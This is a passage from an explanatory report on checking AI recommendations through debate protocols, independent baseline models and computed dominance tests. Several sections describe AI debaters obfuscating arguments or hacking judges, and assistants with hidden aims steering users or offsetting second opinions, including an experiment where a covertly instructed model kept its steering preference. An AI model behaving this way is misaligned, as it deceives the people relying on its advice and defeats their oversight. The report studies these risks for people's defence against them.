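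A debater can do something similar in ordinary language by repeatedly choosing subclaims that are probably true if their answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Eventually the argument contains several false claims that the opponent hasn't identified, and together these can support almost any conclusion.

Suppose one model argues for Supplier A with a five-year cost forecast built from 200 small assumptions about freight, breakage and storage. The model arguing for Supplier B can detect that the total is too low, because firms that use A pay more, but it can't find the bad assumption. If only one assumption is wrong and the manager checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. A sound forecast would pass the same check, and the objection "There's an error somewhere" would sound the same whether the forecast was sound or flawed.

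The manager could check all 200, but then there would be little need for a debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only if its argument is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They doubted that such arguments exist for many important decisions. For example, an experienced buyer may be justified in being 90% confident that a supplier will let the firm down, but unable to write out reasons that an outsider could check step by step.

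The same experiments led to remedies for simpler tricks. To stop a debater from later changing the meaning of a vague statement, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Barnes and Christiano also had judges decide which answer was better rather than whether a claim was true. This format suits a choice between suppliers.

### Prover-estimator debate

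*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in the other side's argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and that subclaim becomes the new topic. She also earns points for predicting the direction of inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates. At the end, a human judges a simple claim.

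Suppose Alice makes 20 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can identify it. Bob gives each a 95% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 points in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Bob can therefore defend himself by reporting his uncertainty honestly, and Alice profits only if she has information that his probabilities leave out.

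The guarantee that Alice will learn to answer correctly rests on five assumptions:

- When Alice is right, she can divide the problem into subclaims that she can answer correctly herself.
- Her argument is stable. If each subanswer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number.
- Bob has access to roughly the same knowledge as Alice and somewhat more computing power.
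- The human judges the final, simple question correctly.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds with nearly the best reply to it.

As an example of stability, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority means reversing a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is 4. Without stability, Bob can still prevent a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, but an honest Alice may also lose. The protocol then rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, and a revised version from July 2026 corrects the error.

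The theorem's conditions are demanding. It guarantees a correct answer with probability above 1 − 5ε only if the first two assumptions each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4, three levels and a target of 95%, each assumption may fail on at most one question in 25,600. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

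Stability, too, is easier to achieve when showing that a better supplier exists than when showing that none does. "A is the best of 401 suppliers" requires A to win 400 comparisons, and a single loss makes the claim false. Suppose A loses one comparison, which is equally likely to be any of the 400. Each comparison then has only a 1/400 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 400. Repeatedly splitting the list in half lowers ρ to 2 at each level but requires nine levels, and the sensitivities multiply. For a claim like this, the protocol saves no work over checking the whole list. "B is cheaper than A" is easier to make stable because the manager can ask for separate evidence, such as a quotation, a current customer's invoice and a trial order, so that the claim doesn't depend on any single document.

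The technical work impressed Barnes but did not persuade her that it removes the original difficulty. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, she wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in her 2020 report. She had been asking how to tell honest but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both leaves that question open. Brown-Cohen and Irving had said they did not know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

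*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a failed attempt to train models with the protocol on questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. However, both roles used a model with only one billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result shows that good incentives in theory do not guarantee good training, but it is weak evidence about what capable models would do.

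### What people and models gain from reading a debate

Experiments have mostly tested simpler debates, in which researchers assign one model the right answer and another the wrong one. Both options are given at the start, so these experiments test how well the judge compares them but not whether debate can surface a better option.

In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In that setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with judges who answered directly. Debate did not consistently beat direct answers when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

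Purchasing looks more like the first situation. The manager could read four hundred price lists but won't, so a debater that cites one adds a fact the manager lacks. If both models are arguing over two quotations already on the manager's desk, the debate adds less.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges on questions they already had opinions about. The study recruited 507 people across five conditions. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn. In consultancy, one copy defended the statement it had been given, true or false.

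With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75% (p = 1.0), although people became more confident. The p-values, adjusted for the number of tests, are the probability of a change at least this large if the method had no effect.

The difference between the two methods is less certain than it appears from these figures. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. The debate group also started lower, below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. If we compare only the final scores, a nine-point gap between groups of this size would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

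Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not instructed them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
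| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy after debate is not statistically significant, though its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = .041). Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. Most of these models probably already knew the relevant facts, so the debate had little to add, and the side arguing for the false answer had a chance to persuade them to abandon a right one. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended with accuracy close to chance.

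An accuracy of 57.6% is too low for the manager in the earlier example, where the assistant always had to show a second supplier. The break-even accuracy there was about 69.5%, so the firm would lose about $2,800 per decision. The human judges' confidence was of some use, however. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 27.6% of judgements had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right. If a manager matched these results and switched suppliers only when that confident, the firm would gain about $360 per decision on average.

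These calculations assume that judging suppliers is as hard as judging unfamiliar science. A manager who can call Supplier B has better evidence than participants who had only the transcript. But the statements in the experiment were either true or false, and it may be harder to tell which of two acceptable suppliers is better.

### Judge hacking and juries

In judge hacking, a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors or biases instead of by being right. This can be easy even when the judge is usually right, if the debater knows where the judge goes wrong. Suppose the judge is a manager who is right about 90% of claims in general but wrong about nearly every foreign supplier's delivery times. A model arguing for a domestic supplier can then win by making delivery times the last disputed point.

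Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

Bob's probabilities in prover-estimator debate don't solve the problem. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Charlie Steiner imagined a judge who rates any negatively worded claim as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can lead the debate to such a claim. If Bob gives the true probability, he loses when the judge decides. If he predicts the judge's answer, his estimates become inconsistent, which Alice can use to score. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said some protocols might be robust to some kinds of it.

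Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce judge hacking. Diversity matters because a debater may find a claim that most of the judges get wrong. If each of seven independent judges has a 70% chance of misjudging the claim, the majority is wrong about 87% of the time, more often than a single judge would be.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When juries decided by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after a debate. When more confident people's judgements were given more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both). People who discussed the debate in small groups were no more accurate afterwards, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

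Discussion could make panels of models less accurate. The researchers instructed some Claude Sonnet 4 judges to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. When three judges had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). When they could disagree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges who had started from the true belief changed their answer more often than those who had started from the false one.

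Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006) on seven-judge panels drawn from different models, while accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly, on panels of seven copies of one model. The mixed judges also played people with different backgrounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

None of these juries faced a debater that was trying to exploit them. The debaters defended fixed statements and did not know what the judges believed. As a simple precaution, a firm could still ask the buyer, the warehouse manager and an accountant to record their verdicts separately before they talk, and choose people who are likely to make different mistakes.

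### Choosing moves with dishonest advisers

Chess is closer to choosing among suppliers, because a position often allows several reasonable moves of different value. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving a player advice from a chess program that might be trying to make the player lose. In one version, an honest program and a deceptive one would debate their recommendations in front of the player.

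Volunteers later tried something similar with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (2023), by the LessWrong user Zane, describes the first game, in which a weak player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players. One adviser wanted the player to win, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. The player knew that some advisers were lying but not which ones. All four talked in a shared chat, so each adviser could criticize the others' suggestions before the player moved.

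The player was rated roughly 800 to 900, the advisers up to about 1,600, and the computer probably 1,200 to 1,300. The player won, but afterwards gave a 70% probability to one of the liars being the honest adviser.

The player had tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of a good one. The advisers suggested many good moves that the player would not otherwise have considered, and the player could often recognise that they were better.

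Luck also helped the player. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move. One of the liars invented a warning that the queen might get trapped, and the player chose a more cautious move. A chess engine later showed that the warning was correct and that the honest adviser's move could have lost the game. The same liar had given good advice for most of the game to build trust, but the computer's position collapsed before the planned betrayal.

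In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1,900. The player lost, and the decisive mistake was capturing a rook on the advice of one of the liars, which left the player's queen open to capture. The honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder, but time was running short and the player made it at once. The advisers couldn't explain much beyond the next move or two to a beginner, so they relied on general principles, and the honest one found it harder to show why his advice was better.

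The organiser described the time limit and the player's confusion over chess notation as confounders. A commenter objected that people who rely on expert advisers really are confused and short of time, and that good advisers should help them with both. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with honest advisers, so the game would not be evidence about deception.

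Both arguments have some merit, and Zane organised only two games, too few to decide between them. The experiment needed comparison games in which the same players had three honest advisers or none. If beginners lost just as often with three honest advisers, the problem would be following advice at all, but if they usually won, the problem would be the lying advisers. Each game took human volunteers more than two hours, but a later commenter pointed out that language models with access to chess programs of different strengths could now fill all five roles.

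## Independent models as a comparison baseline

A critic that sees the assistant's answer may accept its framing. The purchasing manager can avoid this by giving the original task to a baseline model, a separate model that does the task without seeing the assistant's answer. If the two models recommend different suppliers, the manager has a specific difference to investigate. A computed search can serve the same purpose, but a language model can also do tasks that nobody has expressed as a formula.

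### What a difference shows

The procedure has four steps:

1. The manager writes down the task once, including the specification, the quantities and the criteria.
2. The manager sends the same text to the assistant and to the baseline, without showing either model the other's answer.
3. The manager compares the two recommended options and confirms the facts on which they differ, such as price and minimum order.
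4. If the baseline's option is better, the manager asks why the assistant did not recommend it.

It helps to write the task down before reading any answer. A manager who has seen Supplier A's quote might describe the ideal supplier in terms that fit A.

Suppose the baseline recommends Supplier E, and a phone call confirms that E meets the specification and would save $120,000 a year. The manager now knows that choosing Supplier A would give up at least $20,000 a year. The actual loss is larger, because Supplier B, which is in neither model's answer, would save $140,000. If the baseline instead recommends Supplier C, which saves $80,000, the manager learns little more than that A is better than C. If the baseline also recommends A, the comparison has failed to find a better option, which is some evidence that none exists.

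A weaker baseline cannot reveal options it is unable to find. If Supplier B publishes its prices only in Portuguese and the baseline reads Portuguese badly, the baseline's failure to mention B is no evidence against B. A weaker baseline will also disagree with the assistant in many cases where the assistant is right, so the manager should treat a difference as a reason to check rather than count it against the assistant.

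Some differences are noise, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. Asking each model twice would give the manager a rough idea of how much its answers vary.

### The effect of shared misses

A second search is worth less if it tends to fail where the first one failed. To see how much less, suppose that each model misses the best option with probability p. The correlation between their misses is

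r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If the misses are independent, both models miss with probability p² and r is 0. If they always miss together, r is 1. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the probability that the second model misses the option when the first has already missed it, which is p + r(1 − p). The probability that the second model finds it is therefore

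1 − p − r(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 − r)

The table uses p = 0.4, so before any comparison there is a 40% chance that the assistant has passed over the best option. The last column assumes that the manager compares the two recommendations correctly.

| Correlation (r) | Baseline finds the option the assistant missed | Chance that the assistant missed it, if the baseline offers nothing better |
|---|---|---|
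| 0 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 39% |

At a correlation of 0.6, an unsuccessful baseline lowers the manager's doubt only from 40% to 34%.

Whether an independent model misses the same option as the assistant depends on why the assistant missed it. Even very different models will both miss Supplier B if they search the same incomplete directory or rank suppliers by the same incomplete criteria. But if the assistant leaves out Supplier B because its operator has a deal with Supplier A and instructed it to favor them, a model without that instruction could still suggest Supplier B, even if it is a second copy of the same model.

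### How often models make the same mistake

Most measurements of shared errors come from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

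Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option often looks more plausible than the others. The cause hardly matters to the manager. If Supplier A has the best website, two models may both wrongly recommend it for that reason.

Two models that name the same supplier may both have missed a better one. If each model misses the best supplier in 40% of 1,000 contracts (p) and the correlation between their misses is 0.6 (r), both find the best supplier in 504 cases and both miss it in 304. If they name the same inferior supplier in 60% of those 304 cases, they agree 686 times, and in 27% of those agreements a better supplier was available. If their misses were independent and each model that missed chose at random among three inferior suppliers, the share would be only 13%.

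Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two are related. So a manager who buys a second opinion from another vendor could be paying for nearly the same model twice.

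A similar pattern appears when models judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The gap was smaller on a second test, which covered safety, and the experiment does not show what causes the gap.

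This raises the possibility that a weaker but more different model makes a better baseline. If the assistant misses the best option with probability p₁ and the baseline with probability p₂, the baseline finds what the assistant missed with probability

1 − p₂ − r√(p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁)/p₁)

Suppose the assistant misses 40% of the time. A baseline that misses equally often, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.42 with the assistant's, would find 35% of the options the assistant missed. A weaker baseline that misses 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would find 36%. The two are about equally useful here, although the manager would have to check more inferior suppliers with the weaker one. The correlations come from judging pairs of answers and could be quite different for searches.

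Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is loose because that range comes from other studies that used different questions. Some correlation is also expected even among forecasters who work independently, since all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

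The manager can't extend the two-model formula to a larger panel using only the average correlation between pairs of models. That average can understate how often every model is wrong at once, which is when a panel's agreement is most misleading. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted far fewer such cases, and the gap remained with only one model from each provider. The counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

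Models that share a blind spot may also repeatedly pass over the same options. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. Still, a supplier that looks unpromising to one model may be left off the shortlists of many others.

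### Having the right answer and recognising it

A panel of models may produce the right answer and still not help the person who has to choose. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models could not search the internet.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 models is right | 98.4% |
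| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |

On about 43 questions, at least one model chose the right answer but the vote rejected it. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong answer could easily win. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer but that no unsupervised way of combining their answers can recover it. The first claim is too generous, because fifteen people picking at random from four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of the models' knowledge, although their individual scores show that they knew a good deal. With so few options, surfacing the right one is very easy, and nearly all of the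 difficulty is in comparing the options. The second claim may also be too strong, because the researchers report only a simple majority vote and not, for example, a vote among the best four models.

A supplier search differs in both respects. With four hundred firms to choose from, a panel of models is unlikely to name Supplier B by luck. But if one model does find B, the manager does not need the others to vote for it, because B's quotation confirms its price. The manager should therefore check options that only one model named before discarding them as outliers.

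For legal questions, a citation could serve the same purpose as a quotation, since a client can look it up. But when models wrote their own answers in the benchmark, only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. A client can spot a provision that doesn't exist, but needs legal knowledge to notice that a real one doesn't apply.

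Choosing a baseline model by its maker can be misleading. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models on the same benchmark by how often they gave the same answers, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ability explained the groups better than provider did.

### Averaging estimates

Some decisions depend on a number that no one can look up, such as how many cartons will break in transit next year. One way to estimate it is to ask several models and average their answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this approach on problems that call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drink. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions.

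Each answer's error combines the model's average error on that question, which all of its answers share, with that answer's deviation from the average. Averaging repeated answers can cancel only the deviations, and the shared error accounted for about 91% of the variation in error for the median model.

The benefit of a larger team was correspondingly small. Thirty answers from the same model reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The effective number of independent answers in a team of N is

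N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two answers' errors across questions. For 30 answers from one model, with ρ = 0.906, this comes to 1.1. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, for which the formula gives about 1.7.

Debate made the models' answers more similar but not much more accurate. In teams of five, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers by 93%, while the shared error hardly changed. A manager who sees five models give the same breakage rate after debate could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the rate is correct.

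Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The accuracy of a mixture's members mattered far more than how different their errors were.

That result applies to averages. A weak model pulls an average away from the truth, but a manager comparing suppliers can discard a weak model's bad suggestions and keep its one good one. The models were also small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning. Larger models, or models that can look up freight records, might share less error.

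### Open-ended answers

Finding a supplier is more like answering an open-ended question than taking a multiple-choice test, because the models have no list to choose from. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They measured similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scoring each pair of answers. Pairs that mean nearly the same thing score close to 1. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases when asked to describe an iPhone case.

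Two models' answers can score high without expressing the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will resemble each other anyway, because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, a threshold used in the original work. The pairs in the original work exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. No one has yet compared the models with people answering the same requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether models are unusually alike.

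Their reanalysis of one example is more useful to the manager than the scores. Jiang and colleagues had reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had another model label the comparison in each. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest were a long tail of less common ideas, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, rather than a single second group.

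Much of that tail came from 132 answers that each offered several metaphors. Five models wrote most of them, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in these answers. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

If suppliers follow the same pattern, asking a baseline for its single best recommendation will mostly return the obvious firm. The manager would do better to ask both models for long lists, remove the names that appear on both, and check the rest against the specification. However, no one in either project measured whether the rare answers were good.

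### Two reviews from different models

Some direct evidence exists on whether a different model finds what the first one missed, though it comes from reviews of finished work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 items (software, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. According to the author's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the items. Other sessions of the same model reviewed some copies, and models from other companies reviewed others.

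In the main comparison, the original model found 56 of the 150 errors when it reviewed in a new session. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 29 of the 94 that the first review had missed. It found 31% of those missed errors but 43% of all errors, so the two reviewers tended to miss the same ones. Together they found 85 errors (56.7%), a statistically significant improvement over the 64 (42.7%) found in two reviews by the original model.

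This does not show that the difference between the models helped, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a significant difference. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the original model.

The records also warrant caution. Song is the only author, and the reviews by the original model come from his earlier work, which was not peer reviewed. The files contain no raw model output, so no one can verify the reviews. He excluded one run of a related condition after finding that 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The reviews he kept reported from 29 to 56 errors per run, and the headline comparison used one of the higher combinations.

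A program decided whether each review had found an error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It compared the reviews with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in the original model's first run were in English. The language mismatch could have lowered that model's score and made the second model look more useful than it was.

Each item contained one planted omission, such as a missing function. GPT-5.4 found 21% of the omissions and 58% of the factual errors, and the original model found 19% and 48%. Both models were much worse at finding omissions than factual errors, even though they had the whole text. A baseline avoids part of this difficulty because it produces its own answer, so the manager can see Supplier B there instead of having to notice that it is missing.

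### Advisers that expect a second opinion

So far the assistant has behaved the same way whether or not the manager consults a baseline, but it might change its advice if it expects a comparison. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) works out how an adviser should respond if the person they advise may also consult an AI system. In the paper's model, the person takes a weighted average of the advice and their own initial view, and the adviser wants the result to be as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth or may serve the adviser's interests.

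Suppose an assistant's goal is for the firm to spend $60,000 a year on packaging, and it can predict that the baseline's figure will be $40,000. The manager has no initial view and gives the two figures equal weight. If the manager always consults the baseline, the assistant recommends $80,000 and the firm spends the average, $60,000, which is what it would have spent without the second opinion.

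The assistant has less control over the firm's spending if it can't predict whether the manager will consult the baseline. If there is a 50% chance that the manager will, the assistant's best recommendation is $64,000. The firm then spends $64,000 without the baseline and $52,000 with it, and neither amount exactly matches the assistant's target. The assistant also cannot offset any part of the baseline's answer that it fails to predict. The firm therefore has reason to vary its baseline models and not tell the assistant which one it is using.

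Comparing options is better protection than averaging numbers. Two suppliers can't be averaged, and an inflated claim about Supplier A does not change the price Supplier B quoted. An assistant that expects the manager to hear about B gains little by leaving it out, and may do better to mention B and warn that B may be unreliable.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment in which 69 people received numerical advice that the researchers had fixed in advance. When advice from two AI sources appeared automatically, people's final forecasts reflected both sources and their own first guess. No AI in the experiment adjusted its advice, so the offsetting remains a theoretical prediction.

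The study did show that people often go without a second opinion when getting one takes even a little effort. Participants obtained the second source's advice in 50.7% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds. They obtained it in only 19.6% when the code had ten characters and they had eight seconds, partly because many tried and failed. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code. A firm that relies on busy managers to open another program should expect few comparisons, and could run the baseline automatically instead.

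Passing the assistant's advice through other models before it reaches the manager may not remove a hidden aim. In *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, Li (2026) secretly instructed a model to steer users towards one of two options, by deception if necessary. When the model answered users directly, its advice leaned against that option on average. In a second setup, separate calls to the same model first rewrote the instruction as a milder aim, with rules that required honesty and respect for the user's choice. The call that answered the user never saw the original instruction, but its advice leaned towards the target option.

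The experiment covered one model and 25 invented choices, and the people or models that classified the answers may have known which arrangement produced each one. It also passed along an aim rather than a finished recommendation. Even so, removing dishonest methods from a message evidently doesn't always remove the preference behind it.

A baseline can inherit a preference in the same way if the assistant writes its instructions. For example, "Find a supplier with a record of reliable two-week delivery" may describe only Supplier A, even though it sounds neutral. The manager should send the baseline the firm's own specification and the original price lists, not the assistant's summary of them.

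## Comparing the recommendation with a computed best option

A baseline model has to find a better option and judge correctly that it is better. When someone already has a list of the options with their prices and other measurements, a short program can do both jobs, and no model has to argue for anything. The program follows three steps:

1. It lists the available options.
2. It removes those that break one of the principal's constraints, such as a maximum price.
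3. It checks whether any remaining option dominates the recommended one, that is, beats it on some criterion and loses on none.

If one does, the program shows the two options side by side, and the principal can confirm the figures.

### Three flats

Suppose a renter needs one bedroom, can pay up to $3,200 a month and will commute up to 45 minutes. Three flats qualify, and an assistant recommends the one on Elm Street.

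| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute each way |
|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | $3,000 | 30 minutes |
| Mill Road | $2,600 | 25 minutes |
| Park Lane | $2,100 | 40 minutes |

Mill Road dominates Elm Street because its rent is lower and its commute is shorter. If the flats are otherwise alike, anyone who wants to save both money and time is better off at Mill Road, so the program can rank the two flats without data on how the renter weighs money against time.

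Suppose the assistant recommends Mill Road instead. Park Lane costs $500 a month less but adds 15 minutes to each journey, so neither flat dominates and Mill Road passes the test. The longer commute takes ten more hours over 20 working days, so Park Lane is better for a renter who values an hour at less than $50. For a renter who values an hour at $20, Park Lane is worth $300 a month more than Mill Road, but the program does not report it as a better option.

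To catch losses like this, the program needs weights, which are estimates of how much the user values each attribute. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret the same way as forgone value and accepts a recommendation if its expected regret, which requires these weights to calculate, stays below a set tolerance. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates the weights by asking the user to choose between pairs of options. It then looks for the pairs most likely to overturn its leading recommendation and asks about those too. It returns its recommendation with the runner-up and the gap in estimated value between them. This method relies on a weak principal only for their own preferences, which they know best. A renter can say whether 15 minutes is worth $500 without knowing anything about the housing market.

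Like the traveller's minimum restaurant rating in the earlier planning example, the renter's limits can exclude a good option, such as a flat 46 minutes away at $1,500. A program can repeat the search with each limit slightly loosened and show what the renter would gain.

The same test works outside shopping if the options can be measured. *SimTIO* (2026) applies it to traffic plans that a language model helped to design and a simulator scored. After the system has chosen a plan, the researchers check whether another saved plan matched or beat it on all four measures. This check needs no new simulations or model calls, but it covers only the plans the system had already tried.

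### The New York housing audit

Lo, an independent researcher, ran the dominance test on a much larger scale in the New York apartment audit mentioned earlier (a September 2026 preprint). Lo created 150 synthetic renters, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms, a maximum commute and a stated priority. For each renter, a program assembled 120 real listings, of which 40 met every requirement and 80 narrowly broke one. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) picked five listings per answer. Lo made 9,945 model calls across the main audit and several follow-up experiments, of which 9,601 returned usable answers.

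The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, which handled most of the calls, when it received the request and the listings without further guidance.

| | Model's picks | Random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 1.8% | 66.6% |
| Dominated by another qualifying listing | 39.0% | 55.1% |

On a subset of 60 renters, 39.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's picks and 34.3% of Claude Opus 5's were dominated. The best listing that dominated a pick was a median of $900 a month cheaper and typically a few minutes closer to work.

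Each model had the better listings in its prompt, with the rent and commute beside each address, so the loss came from selection rather than missing information.

Clearer instructions did not help either. Lo kept the renter and the listings fixed and changed only the sentence about priorities. When the renter put rent first instead of commuting time, Luna's median recommended rent fell by $646 a month, so the model understood the request. Its picks still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest qualifying flats. When Lo gave an exact rule, to minimise rent and use the commute only to break ties within $50, the gap was $611 a month. A statistical test ruled out an improvement of more than $50 a month. Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same results.

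The length of the list mattered more. In another experiment, Lo gave Luna only qualifying flats, along with the exact rule.

| Flats on the list | Answers that included the cheapest flat | Rent above the five cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | $111 |
| 20 | 72.4% | $356 |
| 40 | 57.1% | $465 |
| 80 | 53.5% | $419 |

A longer list is more likely to contain the best option but, at least for this model, makes the assistant less likely to pick it. A program can sort eighty rents without error. Lo therefore recommends that developers filter and sort in code, use the model to interpret the request and explain the result, and run a dominance check before the user sees the answer. Filtering alone is not enough, because 34.8% of Luna's picks were still dominated when code removed every unsuitable flat first.

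Lo did not test models that could call a sorting tool. An assistant that can write and run code might close much of the gap by itself, and a user can ask it to.

### What the 39% leaves out

Lo warns that the rate of dominated picks depends heavily on the length of the list. The rate was 17.6% with 20 qualifying flats and 51.1% with about 89, because each added flat might beat the one recommended. The gap in rent stayed between $518 and $564 a month. A firm comparing two assistants should therefore give both the same list or compare the gaps in rent.

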